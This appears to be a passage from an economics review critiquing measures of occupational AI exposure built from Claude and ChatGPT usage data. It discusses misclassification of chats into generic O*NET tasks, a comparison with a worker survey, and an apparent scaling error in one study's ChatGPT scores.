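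The users also affect the scores of tasks that pass. For example, if the people who bring a task to Claude hand over 40% of it, its coverage is 0.7, but if workers in general would hand over 70%, it should be 0.85. A covered task always scores between 0.5 and 1, so the error can't exceed a factor of two, but it could change the order of occupations with similar scores.

The missing occupations also differ systematically from the rest. Yin and Ogut find that the occupations most visible in Claude data tend to have higher pay and more graduates, while food preparation, personal care and building maintenance are among the least visible. A low score in these jobs may therefore reflect limited access to AI or a preference for other products. Massenkoff and McCrory's unemployment comparison will understate AI's effect on the exposed group if AI is affecting some of the zero-exposure workers.

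### Chats that end up under generic tasks

Bick and colleagues are concerned with how the classifier matches sampled conversations to O\*NET tasks. An O\*NET task usually combines an activity with a purpose, such as editing a document as part of preparing a legal case. The conversation shows the editing, but often not who is doing it or why. Bick and colleagues say the classifier therefore tends to assign a task that describes only the activity.

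In their clearest example, more than 15% of ChatGPT chats fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. (Yin and Ogut quote 1.6%, from an earlier version of the paper.) Most people who edit at work do it as part of something else, such as writing up research. Designing computer systems and gathering information from various sources are overrepresented in the same way.

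The main danger for observed exposure is that the classifier assigns conversations about a specialised task to a more general one, leaving the specialised task with too few to count. Suppose paralegals have 150 sampled conversations in which Claude helps them edit legal documents, and the classifier files 120 of them under a general editing task. The legal task is left with 30 and scores zero. If it takes up a fifth of a paralegal's time, paralegals' observed exposure is at least 0.1 too low. The occupation with the general editing task may also get credit for work that none of its members brought to Claude.

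Massenkoff and McCrory split conversations between near-identical tasks, but this probably doesn't help here, because editing a legal document and editing a magazine article are different tasks that involve the same activity. Although human checkers accepted most of Anthropic's labels, a general label can describe a chat acceptably and still place it in the wrong occupation.

Misclassification also weakens Yin and Ogut's correction. They calculate each occupation's share of conversations from the same labels. If lawyers' editing counts as editors' work, editors look overrepresented among Claude's users and lawyers look underrepresented. Dividing by the representation ratio then carries the mistake into the reweighted scores.

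### Comparing chats with a survey of workers

Bick and colleagues avoid the classifier by asking workers directly. They use the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 that follows the design of the government's monthly household survey. About 5,000 people took part in each of four rounds, in August and November 2025 and February and May 2026. In total, the researchers could compare 13,920 employed respondents by occupation.

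Each worker types in a job title, which the survey matches to a detailed occupation. The survey then shows the ten most important work activities for that occupation, according to O\*NET. Workers tick the ones they do in their job, and then the ones for which they regularly use generative AI. If 200 people say they prepare financial reports and 80 of them use AI for it, the adoption rate for that activity is 40%. Because the survey records each person's occupation, researchers don't have to guess the purpose of the work.

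To compare the survey with chat data, the researchers grouped the activities into 332 broader ones. The correlation between any two of the four sources (the survey, Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot) was below 0.4. The ten most common activities accounted for 22% of AI use in the survey but between 46% and 61% in the chat data, which fits the idea that too many chats are counted under a few general activities.

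The disagreement probably has causes besides misclassification. If all three companies' classifiers favoured the same general activities, their data should look similar, but the data don't. The companies also count differently. OpenAI classifies individual messages, Anthropic classifies whole conversations, and Microsoft can divide a conversation among several activities.

Chats and workers are also different units. Bick and colleagues show that the number of chats about a task depends on three things:

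*chats about a task = amount of that work in the economy × share of it done with AI × chats needed each time*

Suppose 1,000 people do each of two tasks, and half of them use AI. If the first task takes each user ten chats and the second takes one, the first produces 5,000 chats and the second 500, even though adoption is the same. The survey can account for how common a task is, but not for how many chats it takes.

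The comparison is also a limited test of observed exposure because its Claude data come from Anthropic's March 2025 release, which predates both samples behind the scores and contains no API traffic. Bick and colleagues name Massenkoff and McCrory among researchers who measure exposure by occupations' shares of chats, and say that such measures are probably inaccurate. That description has the same flaw as Yin and Ogut's, because observed exposure depends on which tasks pass the threshold, not on each occupation's share of chats. Wrong labels can still affect the measure by changing which tasks pass.

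The survey's respondents come from a commercial panel of paid survey-takers. The researchers weight the answers to match the population, and the results agree well with official data on pay and industries, but panel members may still be more comfortable with technology than other workers. The survey also covers only ten activities per occupation and relies on people to report their own AI use accurately.

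The survey only covers AI that workers use themselves, which is a more serious gap for a measure of displacement risk. If a company connects Claude to its help page to answer customers directly, the remaining customer service staff may truthfully say that they don't use AI. Bick and colleagues find that clerical and administrative workers use AI less than exposure ratings predict, and suggest that limited technical skills and privacy rules hold them back. Some of that work may instead be moving to software that no clerical worker operates. API traffic can reveal this kind of automation, so while the survey is a better guide than Claude usage data to how many workers use AI, it is not necessarily a better guide to whose work AI is replacing.

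### Anthropic's reply and the ChatGPT data

When Anthropic launched a tool in July for asking Claude about the Economic Index, it acknowledged that the Index reflects Claude usage "rather than the labor market as a whole" (Anthropic, 2026). That description is fair, but it raises a concern about observed exposure, which Massenkoff and McCrory use to sort the whole American workforce into exposed and unexposed groups. They say the measure "can readily incorporate other usage data", but the published scores are still based on usage data from Claude alone.

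Steele and Cruz's *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* combines the August 2025 Claude data with figures on workplace use of ChatGPT from May to July 2025. People use both products a great deal for creative thinking, working with computers and documenting information. Making decisions and finding and interpreting information also rank high among uses of ChatGPT, while teaching and giving advice rank high among uses of Claude. A measure that uses only Claude data may therefore miss some kinds of work.

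The table shows how the second source changes their scores.

| Data | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 14.5% | 5% | 62% |
| ChatGPT only | 32.7% | 27% | 40% |
| Both, averaged | 23.6% | 15.8% | 49.8% |

Adding ChatGPT data raises the average exposure score and narrows the differences between occupations, but neither change is good evidence about exposure. The ChatGPT figures cover only O\*NET's 41 broad activities, which make jobs look alike, and Steele and Cruz had to estimate the figures for four activities from similar ones.

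The ChatGPT scores also appear too high. Steele and Cruz assumed that AI could do between 5% and 30% of each activity, depending on how much people use ChatGPT for it, so a weighted average can't be 40%, or even 32.7%. Their description suggests they used weights that add up to 100 and then divided by the 41 activities, which would make every score about 2.4 times too large. Without that inflation, the ChatGPT scores would run from about 11% to 16%, and the combined average would be about 14%, almost the same as with Claude alone.

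More detailed data would make a better test. Bick and colleagues already use a February 2026 release from OpenAI to compare the 332 activities, which are coarser than O\*NET's tasks but much finer than a list of 41. If Massenkoff and McCrory could match such data to tasks, some work that is rare in Claude's traffic might pass the threshold.

Yin and Ogut show that combining platforms can reduce the bias from any one of them, as long as the platforms don't all overrepresent the same occupations. If one platform overrepresents an occupation ninefold and another threefold, an equal mix still overrepresents it sixfold. More chat data also wouldn't show how many people do the same work without AI. Researchers can learn that only by asking workers or observing them.
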